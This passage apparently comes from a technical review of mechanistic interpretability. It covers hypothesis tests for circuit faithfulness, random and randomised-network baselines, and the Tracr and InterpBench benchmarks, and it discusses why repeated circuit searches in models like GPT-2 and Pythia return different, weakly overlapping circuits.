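The independence test is about the complement. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the complement's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score:

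$$H_0:\ s(\bar{C}(x), y) \perp s(M(x), y).$$

Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then repeatedly shuffled one set across the prompts and measured again. The circuit fails if the real scores show more dependence than almost all of the shuffled ones. A circuit can pass this test without being necessary. If its complement had a logit difference of exactly 3 on every prompt, the complement would always give the right answer, but the circuit would still pass because a constant is independent of everything.

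The minimality test uses the change $\delta(e, C)$ that results from removing one edge $e$. Some change is almost inevitable, so the test needs a standard for how small a change is negligible:

1. Add a random path from the input to the output to the circuit, with at least one new edge. Shi and colleagues call the result an inflated circuit, $C'$.
2. Remove one of the new edges, $e'$, at random, and record the change in score.
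3. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, to find out how much the score changes when one removes an edge that presumably doesn't matter.
4. Remove an edge $e$ of the original circuit and compare the change with those from step 3.

The null hypothesis is that the edge matters more than at least 90 per cent of the added ones:

$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e, C) > \delta(e', C')\big) > 0.9.$$

Rejecting this hypothesis for even one edge means that the circuit isn't minimal. Testing many edges makes a false alarm more likely, so Shi and colleagues divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of edges tested. The procedure assumes that the added paths are useless. If the circuit is incomplete, some of them will contain edges that the model uses, and the circuit's own edges will look less important by comparison.

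The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits $R$. Let $g(C)$ be the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The null hypotheses for sufficiency and partial necessity are

$$H_0:\ P\big(g(C) < g(R)\big) < 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_0:\ P\big(g(\bar{C}) > g(\bar{R})\big) \le 0.9.$$

To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. To pass the partial necessity test, removing it must do more damage than removing at least 90 per cent of random circuits.

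Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. Suppose a candidate would beat exactly 90 per cent of all possible random circuits. The probability that it beats at least $k$ of the 100 is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.9^{\,j}\; 0.1^{\,100-j},$$

which is 5.8 per cent for $k = 95$ and 2.4 per cent for $k = 96$. The candidate must therefore beat at least 96 to pass at the 5 per cent level. This is a demanding standard, since a circuit that really beats 95 per cent of random circuits would pass only 44 per cent of the time. With fewer than 29 random circuits, no candidate could pass at all, even by beating every one.

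Scarce data makes these two tests harder to pass, but it makes the three idealised tests easier, because a circuit passes those when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. Take a circuit that beats the model on 20 per cent of prompts. If it wins on two prompts out of ten, the p-value of the equivalence test is 0.18, and the circuit passes. If it wins on 20 out of 100, it clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, and the same caution applies to minimality. (The caption of their main results table describes passes as rejections, but their text and p-values show that it is the other way round.)

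### Results for six published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits from networks built with Tracr, for which the correct circuits are known, and four from trained models. One Tracr network computes the proportion of "x" characters so far, and the other reverses a sequence. Of the four circuits from trained models, one is an induction circuit in a two-layer model. It continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other three are for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range of years.

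| Circuit | Equivalence: share of prompts where the circuit beats the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality | Sufficiency: share of the model in the random circuits it beats | Partial necessity, against random circuits of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | always equal (pass) | 1.000 (pass) | pass | – | – |
| Tracr, reversal | always equal (pass) | 1.000 (pass) | pass | – | – |
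| Induction | 0.03 (fail) | 0.669 (pass) | pass | 30% | pass |
| IOI | 0.24 (fail) | 0.01 (fail) | fail | 90% | pass |
| Greater-Than | 0.07 (fail) | 0.000 (fail) | fail | 90% | pass |
| Docstring | 0.10 (fail) | 0.01 (fail) | pass | 30% | fail |

All four circuits from trained models fail the equivalence test because they usually score below the model. The induction circuit passes the independence test, but with only 40 stretches of text, the test may have had too little power to detect a dependence. The minimality result for Docstring is doubtful because the main text counts it as a pass, while an appendix counts it as a fail and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the added ones.

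The IOI circuit, with about 3 per cent of the edges, is more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of them. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size almost never contains the whole IOI circuit. If each edge had an independent 90 per cent chance of being included, about 104 of the IOI circuit's 1,041 edges would be missing on average, and the chance of having them all would be about 1 in $10^{48}$. Random circuits are more likely to contain a small circuit by accident, which helps explain why the induction and Docstring circuits are more faithful only than random circuits with a smaller share of the edges.

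Shi and colleagues also tested whether a circuit is the whole mechanism. If it is, a random circuit should be equally faithful only when it contains that circuit. They compared the probability that a random circuit is equally faithful with the probability that it contains the circuit, at different sizes, and found that the two matched better for induction than for Docstring.

Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random edges drawn only from its complement. The last column of the table compares the circuits with random circuits from the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues also found that corrupting the entire network did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone.

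Corrupting only the circuit can do more damage than corrupting every signal, because damage is measured as distance from the model's normal score. Suppose the normal logit difference is 3.5. With every signal corrupted, the network favours neither name, so the difference is 0, which is 3.5 away from normal. With only the circuit corrupted, the remaining edges might favour the wrong name and produce a difference of −1, which is 4.5 away. The pattern disappeared when the signals were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially under resampling.

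The failures on minimality suggest that these circuits could be smaller. Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with those whose removal had changed the score least. They could remove about 50 per cent of the Greater-Than circuit and 20 per cent of the IOI circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness. This would shrink the IOI circuit from 1,041 edges to about 830, or from 3.2 to 2.6 per cent of the graph. Its faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

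### Which random circuits to compare with

Random sets of edges are the easiest baseline for a circuit to beat. For example, Conmy and colleagues found a 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 157 of the model's 32,491 edges lead into the output, so about 72 per cent of random 68-edge sets contain none of them. Such a set transmits nothing from the clean prompt to the output, so beating it shows only that the circuit is connected.

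Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits in Pythia with 100 random subgraphs that had the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. By the binomial calculation, this supports the claim that a circuit beats at least 97 per cent of such subgraphs, but they may be easy to beat. When each circuit was removed from its model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75, and to at most one prompt in 225 for the other six. This result also needs a comparison, at least in the smallest model, where the circuits contain nearly a third of all edges, because removing a random third might also destroy the model's ability to copy.

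Shi and colleagues made the random circuits stronger by building them from complete paths, so every edge can carry information from the prompt to the output. They built each path by starting at the input and repeatedly moving to a random later node until they reached the output. They added paths until the circuit was large enough.

A random path can still be too easy a comparison if the circuit contains components that random paths rarely include. Only about 3 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small lead into MLP blocks, so 100 random edges include about three of them. A 100-edge circuit with 30 such edges may outperform the random edges just because it uses the MLP blocks more. A researcher can control for this by replacing each edge of the circuit with a random edge between the same types of component.

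Matching by type may not be enough, because some components matter far more than others of the same type. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-2 small changed its answer on IOI prompts when one component's output was replaced with its output on another prompt. The answer changed 99.9 per cent of the time for the first MLP block, and an average of 2.8 per cent of the time for the components of the published circuit. A circuit that includes the first block could therefore beat nearly every random circuit that leaves it out, even if its other edges were poorly chosen. Matching edges by layer as well as type would remove this advantage.

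A harder test compares the circuit with the most damaging alternatives one can find. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models tell whether a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". Their score was the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of over 400 nouns for things.

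One test used EAP-IG on four models and added edges until the circuit recovered at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. This took 1.7 per cent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 per cent in the others, counting all links between the same two components as one edge. The circuits had a faithfulness of 0.86 to 0.92, which was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than that of random sets of the same size, so the random sets recovered almost nothing.

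Punzo and colleagues then ablated only the 20 edges with the highest scores. For comparison, they ablated the edges ranked 21 to 40, 41 to 60 and so on up to 200, and also 100 random sets of 20 edges from the same range. The faithfulness that remained was:

| Model | Without the top 20 edges | Without the most damaging group of adjacent ranks | Without the most damaging of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
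| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

All the alternatives consisted of edges EAP-IG had ranked highly, so this comparison is much stronger evidence than one with random edges. It shows that the most important edges are in the top 20, but not that all 20 are important. The connection from the input to the first MLP block has one of the highest scores in these models, and every alternative in the table excludes it. If ablating that edge alone caused most of the damage, any set that included it would look essential.

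The same ambiguity affects another of their checks. They deleted the top 20 edges and searched the remaining graph for a backup circuit, but found none with a faithfulness above 0.056. This could mean that the model has no second mechanism, or that any mechanism would need the first MLP block. Ablating the 20 edges one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rerunning the search on randomised networks

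Random circuits are also a weak baseline because they are not the result of a search. A program that tries thousands of circuits may find one that scores well by accident, and that circuit would beat nearly all random ones. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the same search on networks that have no relevant mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such a test for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the large number of regions they tested.

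For circuits, the test would work like this:

1. Run the search on the trained network and compute a score for the circuit, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Run the whole search again on each copy and score the resulting circuit in that copy, which gives $T_1, \ldots, T_B$.
4. Compute the p-value

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

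The trained network counts as one of the $B + 1$ networks, so the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(B+1)$. This minimum is 0.048 with 20 random copies and 0.0099 with 100. If one of 20 copies does as well as the trained network, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the circuit fails the test at the 5 per cent level.

How long the test takes depends on the search method. Attribution methods make it quick, but ACDC took three and a half hours on the billion-parameter Pythia model, so 20 more runs of that length would take about three days.

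Scoring circuits by their KL divergence from the full network can make copies of the model with random weights appear to have better circuits than the trained model. Such a copy may give nearly the same output for every prompt, so even an empty circuit would have a KL divergence close to zero from it. Measuring the circuit's accuracy on the task avoids this problem, because a circuit gets no credit for matching a network that can't do the task.

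The paper's experiments tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal signals, rather than circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies, because even random layers pass on a lot of information about the words in the review. Circuits are open to the same problem, since the paper cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which exhaustive searches of toy models found explanations even for random networks.

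The paper acknowledges that this test is still easy to pass. Almost any trained language model differs from a random one in ways unrelated to the task. Randomising only one block, or using a copy of the model from early in training, gives a more specific comparison. If a search finds an equally good circuit in a version of the model that can't do the task yet, the circuit can't explain how the model learned to do it.

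### Compiling a known mechanism with Tracr

A circuit can do better than chance and still be incorrect. To check whether it is correct, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know, for example because they wrote it themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head.

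The program that computes the proportion of "x" characters has two steps. On the input "xacx", an MLP block first marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to and including each character, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
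3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each operation's result its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other operation uses.
6. Convert everything into ordinary weight matrices.

In the compiled network for this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the proportions.

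Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed that the edge that carries each token's position to the head is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the positions are the same on every prompt. A circuit that includes this edge could therefore pass Shi and colleagues' minimality test under zero ablation and fail it under resampling.

Compiled networks are also unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they store each intermediate result separately, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping directions. A search method could do well on Tracr networks by exploiting this sparsity and separation.

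### Training a known mechanism with InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits but more natural weights, so they trained new transformers to imitate the internal computations of the compiled ones. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. One implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and the other 85 implement Tracr programs.

The training method assigns each part of the program to a part of the new network and then combines three goals. The network must give the right answers, and it must also respond like the program when the researchers swap in a signal from another input. For example, if the marks for "axxa", which are 0, 1, 1, 0, replace the marks for "xacx", the program outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network must do the same when its corresponding MLP block receives the signal from "axxa".

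These two goals alone don't prevent other parts of the network from contributing to the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a third goal to an earlier method, which penalises the network if its output changes when they swap the signal of a part that has no role in the program. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output without this penalty. When the penalty was included, swapping the signal of one such part changed at most 9 per cent of the outputs in any of the 16 main networks, and usually none.

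The weights of InterpBench networks look much more natural than those of Tracr networks. For the proportion task, the KL divergence between the weight distribution of one MLP matrix and that of a normally trained network was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. ACDC generally had more trouble finding the circuits in InterpBench networks than in Tracr networks.

The known circuits are not a perfect ground truth, however. In the network that compares opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the outputs, although swapping it changed none. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the accuracy of the classification networks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. On the proportion task, accuracy was zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value and 84 per cent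 when they had to be within 0.25.

A circuit that is correct by construction can therefore fail a standard faithfulness test. One reason is that the training swapped only one outside component at a time, so replacing all of them together may still be harmful. Components outside the circuit can also supply constants, which swapping doesn't change. For the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components at once, partly to discourage backups. These imperfections also matter for the experiments in which Geng and colleagues used InterpBench to show that faithfulness scores can be higher for the wrong circuit.

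### How well searches recover known circuits

Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare each method's ranking of the edges with the known circuit. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Mueller and colleagues use the same measure in MIB for an InterpBench-style network that they trained on IOI.

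A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right small circuit. Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, 100 of them in the true circuit, and a method places those 100 at ranks 401 to 500. Only 400 of the 9,900 other edges rank above them, so the AUROC is 0.96. But a circuit made of the top 100 edges would contain no correct edges. The share of kept edges that are correct is more informative for claims about compactness.

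On the 16 main networks, ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and than two methods that learn masks, one over nodes and one over edges. Its advantage was large over EAP but very small over edge masks. EAP-IG was not significantly different from ACDC (p = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on 16 networks could easily miss a moderate difference. On a network that checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

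### From known mechanisms to ordinary models

These rankings don't reliably hold for ordinary language models. ACDC and EAP-IG performed similarly on InterpBench, but in the Pythia models ACDC's copying circuits were far more accurate than EAP-IG circuits of the same size. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench but much better on MIB, where its score for IOI in GPT-2 small was close to perfect. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in the InterpBench networks, possibly because the networks had been trained until they made no errors. EAP depends on gradients, so its poor results there may reflect how the networks were made.

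InterpBench networks also lack much of what makes circuits hard to find in language models. Each performs only one task, so its components don't need to serve many purposes, and its training discourages redundancy by penalising contributions from outside the circuit. In the InterpBench network for IOI, swapping the signal of one component in the circuit changed the answer at least 48 per cent of the time. In GPT-2 small, doing the same to a component of the published circuit changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the mechanism in GPT-2 small may be more spread out or more redundant.

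They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit in a small network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large language model. Passing the benchmark shows that a method can find a compact circuit when the network has one. It doesn't show that GPT-2 or Llama uses a compact circuit for a given task, or that only one circuit could explain the behaviour.

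## Repeating the search and comparing the circuits it finds

Calling a circuit the mechanism behind a behaviour implies that no very different circuit would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it, and found that many different circuits passed.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

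Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They checked its subnetworks one by one and found many that compute XOR on their own. They then interpreted each of these circuits by treating its neurons as logic gates, and accepted an interpretation only if the neurons' activity always matched the gates' outputs. A single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

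Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR has more than one algorithm. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" have different intermediate results. To test whether some neurons held an intermediate result, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several different places.

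Even a circuit that passes the usual tests without error may therefore not be the only explanation. This matters for claims about compactness, because ten different circuits with 3 per cent of the edges each could together involve 30 per cent of the network's edges. Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

### How the sample of prompts changes the circuit

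Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the circuits it finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, changed how they corrupted prompts, and combined scores using the median instead of the mean. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits, and no version of the method was consistently more stable than the others.

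The approximations in EAP and EAP-IG add to the instability, but they aren't its only source. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers also computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt, and this effect varied widely between prompts. What a search tries to estimate is the average

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\, S(e, x, x'),$$

where $S(e, x, x')$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. Because the search keeps only the edges with the highest estimates, a small error can decide whether an edge is in the circuit.

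Suppose only one of two edges can take the last place in a circuit. Their true average effects are 0.11 and 0.10, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge gets the higher estimate 44 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. With 10,000 prompts, this still happens 8 per cent of the time. If hundreds of edges lie close to the cut-off, two searches can return noticeably different circuits even though the true averages haven't changed. Disagreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that a model has several mechanisms.

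### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose. They first ran DiscoGP as usual, then ran it again with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(\ell_e).$$

Here $R$ contains the edges that earlier runs selected, and $\sigma(\ell_e)$ is close to 1 if the mask of edge $e$ is likely to be open. The search can still reuse an edge, but reuse adds a penalty.

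Repeating the search for IOI in GPT-2 small gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each answered every prompt correctly with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges. Their edge overlap (IoU), the number of shared edges divided by the number in at least one of the circuits, is 96 / 2,351, or 4.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about

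$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, for an IoU of 1.9 per cent. The observed overlap is about twice that, and the difference isn't luck, since the number of edges shared by random sets has a standard deviation of only about 6.5. Some of the excess could arise simply because both circuits favour the same types of edges or the same layers.

The chance level depends on circuit size, so it helps to put several of their IOI results side by side:

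| Search | Edges per circuit | IoU | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, two random starts | 897 and 971 | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | about 500 | 34.0% (least similar pair) | 0.8% |
| Edge Pruning, task-specific loss | about 320 | 6.4% (least similar pair) | 0.5% |

Without the penalty, DiscoGP's circuits overlap about 13 times as much as random sets would. The IoU of 4.1 per cent is also unusually low for runs with the penalty. In a series of 20 such runs, the first two circuits had an IoU of 12.9 per cent.

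The two circuits with 96 shared edges also share many nodes. Each includes around 70 per cent of the nodes in the graph, so neither is compact if one counts nodes instead of edges. Of the nodes in at least one circuit, 64 per cent are in both, compared with 54 per cent expected by chance. The circuits differ mostly in how they connect their nodes.

Edge Pruning's results show that the amount of overlap depends partly on what the circuit has to reproduce. Its usual KL loss covers the whole vocabulary, while the task-specific loss scores only the answer. Switching to the task-specific loss reduced the lowest IoU from 0.34 to 0.064, although accuracy was high with both losses (97 and 99 per cent). On the Docstring task, the lowest IoU fell from 0.344 to 0.109. Chen and colleagues conclude that the KL loss makes the search seem stable because it retains edges that the task doesn't need. But the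 task-specific loss may also constrain the search too little, allowing circuits that reach the answer in a way the model doesn't.

Small changes affected the other methods too. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer, the circuits it returned averaged 353 edges, and only 174 edges appeared in every run. Changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuit EAP found, and the overlap between circuits fell as they grew.

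### The argument from equal sums

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why such different circuits can work equally well. It assumes each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's logits on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Different sets of edges can have the same sum. For example, if five edges add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference on some prompt, then the first edge alone, the second and fifth together, and the third and fourth together all add 5.

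For two circuits to be interchangeable, their sums must nearly match on every prompt. The proof argues that there are so many possible circuits that some pairs must match:

1. List the contributions of each edge to all the relevant logits on all the prompts. This gives $D$ numbers per edge.
2. Divide the possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If no contribution is larger than $B$, the sums for circuits with $s$ edges fall into at most $K = (\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ cells.
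3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits share a cell, so their sums differ by at most $\delta$ in each of the $D$ numbers.
4. If some cell contains enough circuits, at least two of them also have a low IoU.
5. If the model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and a circuit's logits are all within less than $\gamma/2$ of the model's, the circuit gives the same answers as the model.

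Two circuits in the same cell resemble each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. The proof assumes that every circuit it covers has logits close to the full model's. The theorem therefore suggests why faithful circuits might have few edges in common, but it doesn't prove that a model has more than one such circuit.

The counting argument also guarantees much less when the matching circuits must have little overlap. There are about $10^{1937}$ circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. If we record only the logit difference on each prompt and set $\delta$ to the largest contribution of any edge, there are up to 2,001 cells per prompt. This guarantees two matching circuits for up to 586 prompts, but only for up to 26 if the two must also have an IoU of at most 0.1. Low-overlap pairs may exist for many more prompts, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

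The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful, because a linear approximation around the full model may not hold for a change as large as setting 97 per cent of the edges to zero. In the IOI circuit, for example, a signal from an S-inhibition head changes where a name mover attends, so the signal's effect on the output depends on the information at that position. The theorem also leaves out layer normalisation.

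### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They gave Pythia models the same copying task in five conditions. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training text, and the fifth mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each condition and model, they drew new words and prompts three times and ran ACDC on each draw, which gave 75 circuits.

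| Model | IoU, same condition | IoU, different conditions | IoU expected by chance | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

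Circuits found for the same condition (rare words or common words) overlap slightly more than circuits from different conditions, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps. But most of the difference between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit also appears between two searches in the same condition. A researcher who compared only one circuit from each condition might mistake this difference for evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

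In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on prompts from another draw, it was about as accurate as on prompts from its own draw. The ratio of the two accuracies averaged 0.99 to 1.02, depending on the model.

On their own, the edges shared by all five conditions recover 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closes at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model with 160 million or more parameters. The larger models therefore seem to have a common set of useful edges, but no single search finds all of them.

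The set of components shared by all five conditions fits what is already known about copying. Heads that attend to the previous token are over-represented in it, and so are induction heads in the three largest models. In Pythia-1B, the set includes every head that met the researchers' criterion for an induction head.

One of their main statistics is harder to interpret. They report that edges unique to one condition improve accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own. But in all five models, the accuracy these edges add in their own condition equals the whole difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuit. They therefore seem to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including many that other conditions also use. If so, the result confirms that whole circuits transfer well, as the table shows, but provides little evidence about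 the edges unique to one condition.

The averages also hide a difference between rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92 per cent of common-word prompts right, but circuits for common words got only 72 per cent of rarer-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain many of the same edges as the circuits for common words. This explanation is plausible, but the circuits for common words do leave out something that helps with rarer ones.

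They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, and circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. The circuits for rarer nouns weren't systematically larger, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models. Edges shared by at least three conditions recovered, on average, 99.6 to 103.8 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

### A task with two known mechanisms

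A transfer test is useful only if circuits fail it when their mechanisms differ. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the earlier text and answer from a table it memorised in training.

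Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the memorised answers. So the researchers knew before running ACDC that the two rules depended on different components in those six models.

Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, while 0.14 would be expected by chance from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random between the two rules' answers. The same procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models where each input needs only one of them.

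### One computation or several

According to both studies, a single search can't identify *the* circuit for a task, since another run may return different edges that work equally well. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the model contains several distinct mechanisms, all active in normal use, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues think different searches find different parts of the same computation. They accept, however, that the model may also have several independent pathways.

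The transfer tests can't show whether a circuit is the only one in the model that does the task. Suppose a model had two separate mechanisms for copying, and each worked for both rare and common words. A circuit for either mechanism would pass every transfer test. The task with two rules doesn't cover this case, because its mechanisms do different jobs.

Another of their experiments has a similar limitation. They replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another frequency band, and models with 160 million parameters or more then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time. But the replacement worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but does not show whether it computes the answer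 in the same way.

Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits are a more direct test of independence, and they don't behave like separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges (93 per cent) in place. If the second circuit were independent, the model should still do the task, but it does no better than guessing. Removing the second circuit instead also reduces the model to guessing.

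Both circuits may need some of the 96 edges they share, or the second circuit may work without them but be overridden by misleading signals from the rest of the network, which is also still running. Removing the 96 edges from each circuit and testing what remains with everything else set to zero would help distinguish these explanations. DiscoGP's completeness term complicates the interpretation because it rewards the search for producing this outcome.

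Chen and colleagues argue against a common core mainly on the grounds that the intersection keeps shrinking as more circuits are compared. Across 20 ordinary runs on IOI, the circuits had about 987 edges each, but only 20 edges were in all of them, and only 11 with the overlap penalty. However, a strict intersection is a poor way to look for a core. If each search independently finds an important edge 90 per cent of the time, only 12 per cent of such edges will appear in all 20 circuits. In Pythia, too, the edges common to all conditions were insufficient, but those common to most conditions were enough.

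Random sets of this size would have no edges in common, so even 20 shared edges are unlikely to be chance. The 20 ordinary circuits together cover 6,560 edges, while random ones would cover about 15,000. The 11 edges that remain with the penalty can do most of the task by themselves. These results point more to a shared core with many interchangeable additions than to 20 separate mechanisms.

The studies also used different tests. Chen and colleagues' circuits work under zero ablation. ACDC found the Pythia circuits using corrupted values instead, but in the three larger models those circuits nearly stop working under zero ablation. Applying the overlap penalty to Pythia's copying task and counting the edges that most runs share would make the results easier to compare.

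### Comparing circuits from two models

Researchers also use overlap to decide whether two models do a task the same way. This requires further choices, such as which part of the circuit to compare and what to do about ties. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which three-quarters of the weights were zero.

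Sheng and Fu first ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them, and took the top ten from each model. The average IoU was 0.67, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the order it listed them, so both models' top tens could include the same heads just because those came first. When they broke ties at random, the IoU fell to 0.03, although the circuits and their scores were unchanged.

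They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer, type of component and role in the task. The IoU was 0.163, close to the 0.155 of a random baseline that took the scores into account. A separate analysis of individual weights found no overlap. The measured overlap between the same two models therefore ranges from most of a circuit to none of it, depending on the comparison.

A high IoU can also be uninformative. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same model, the groups of connections they found had an IoU of 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Random sets can overlap this much when there are few candidates. For example, any two sets of ten from a pool of 12 have at least eight members in common.

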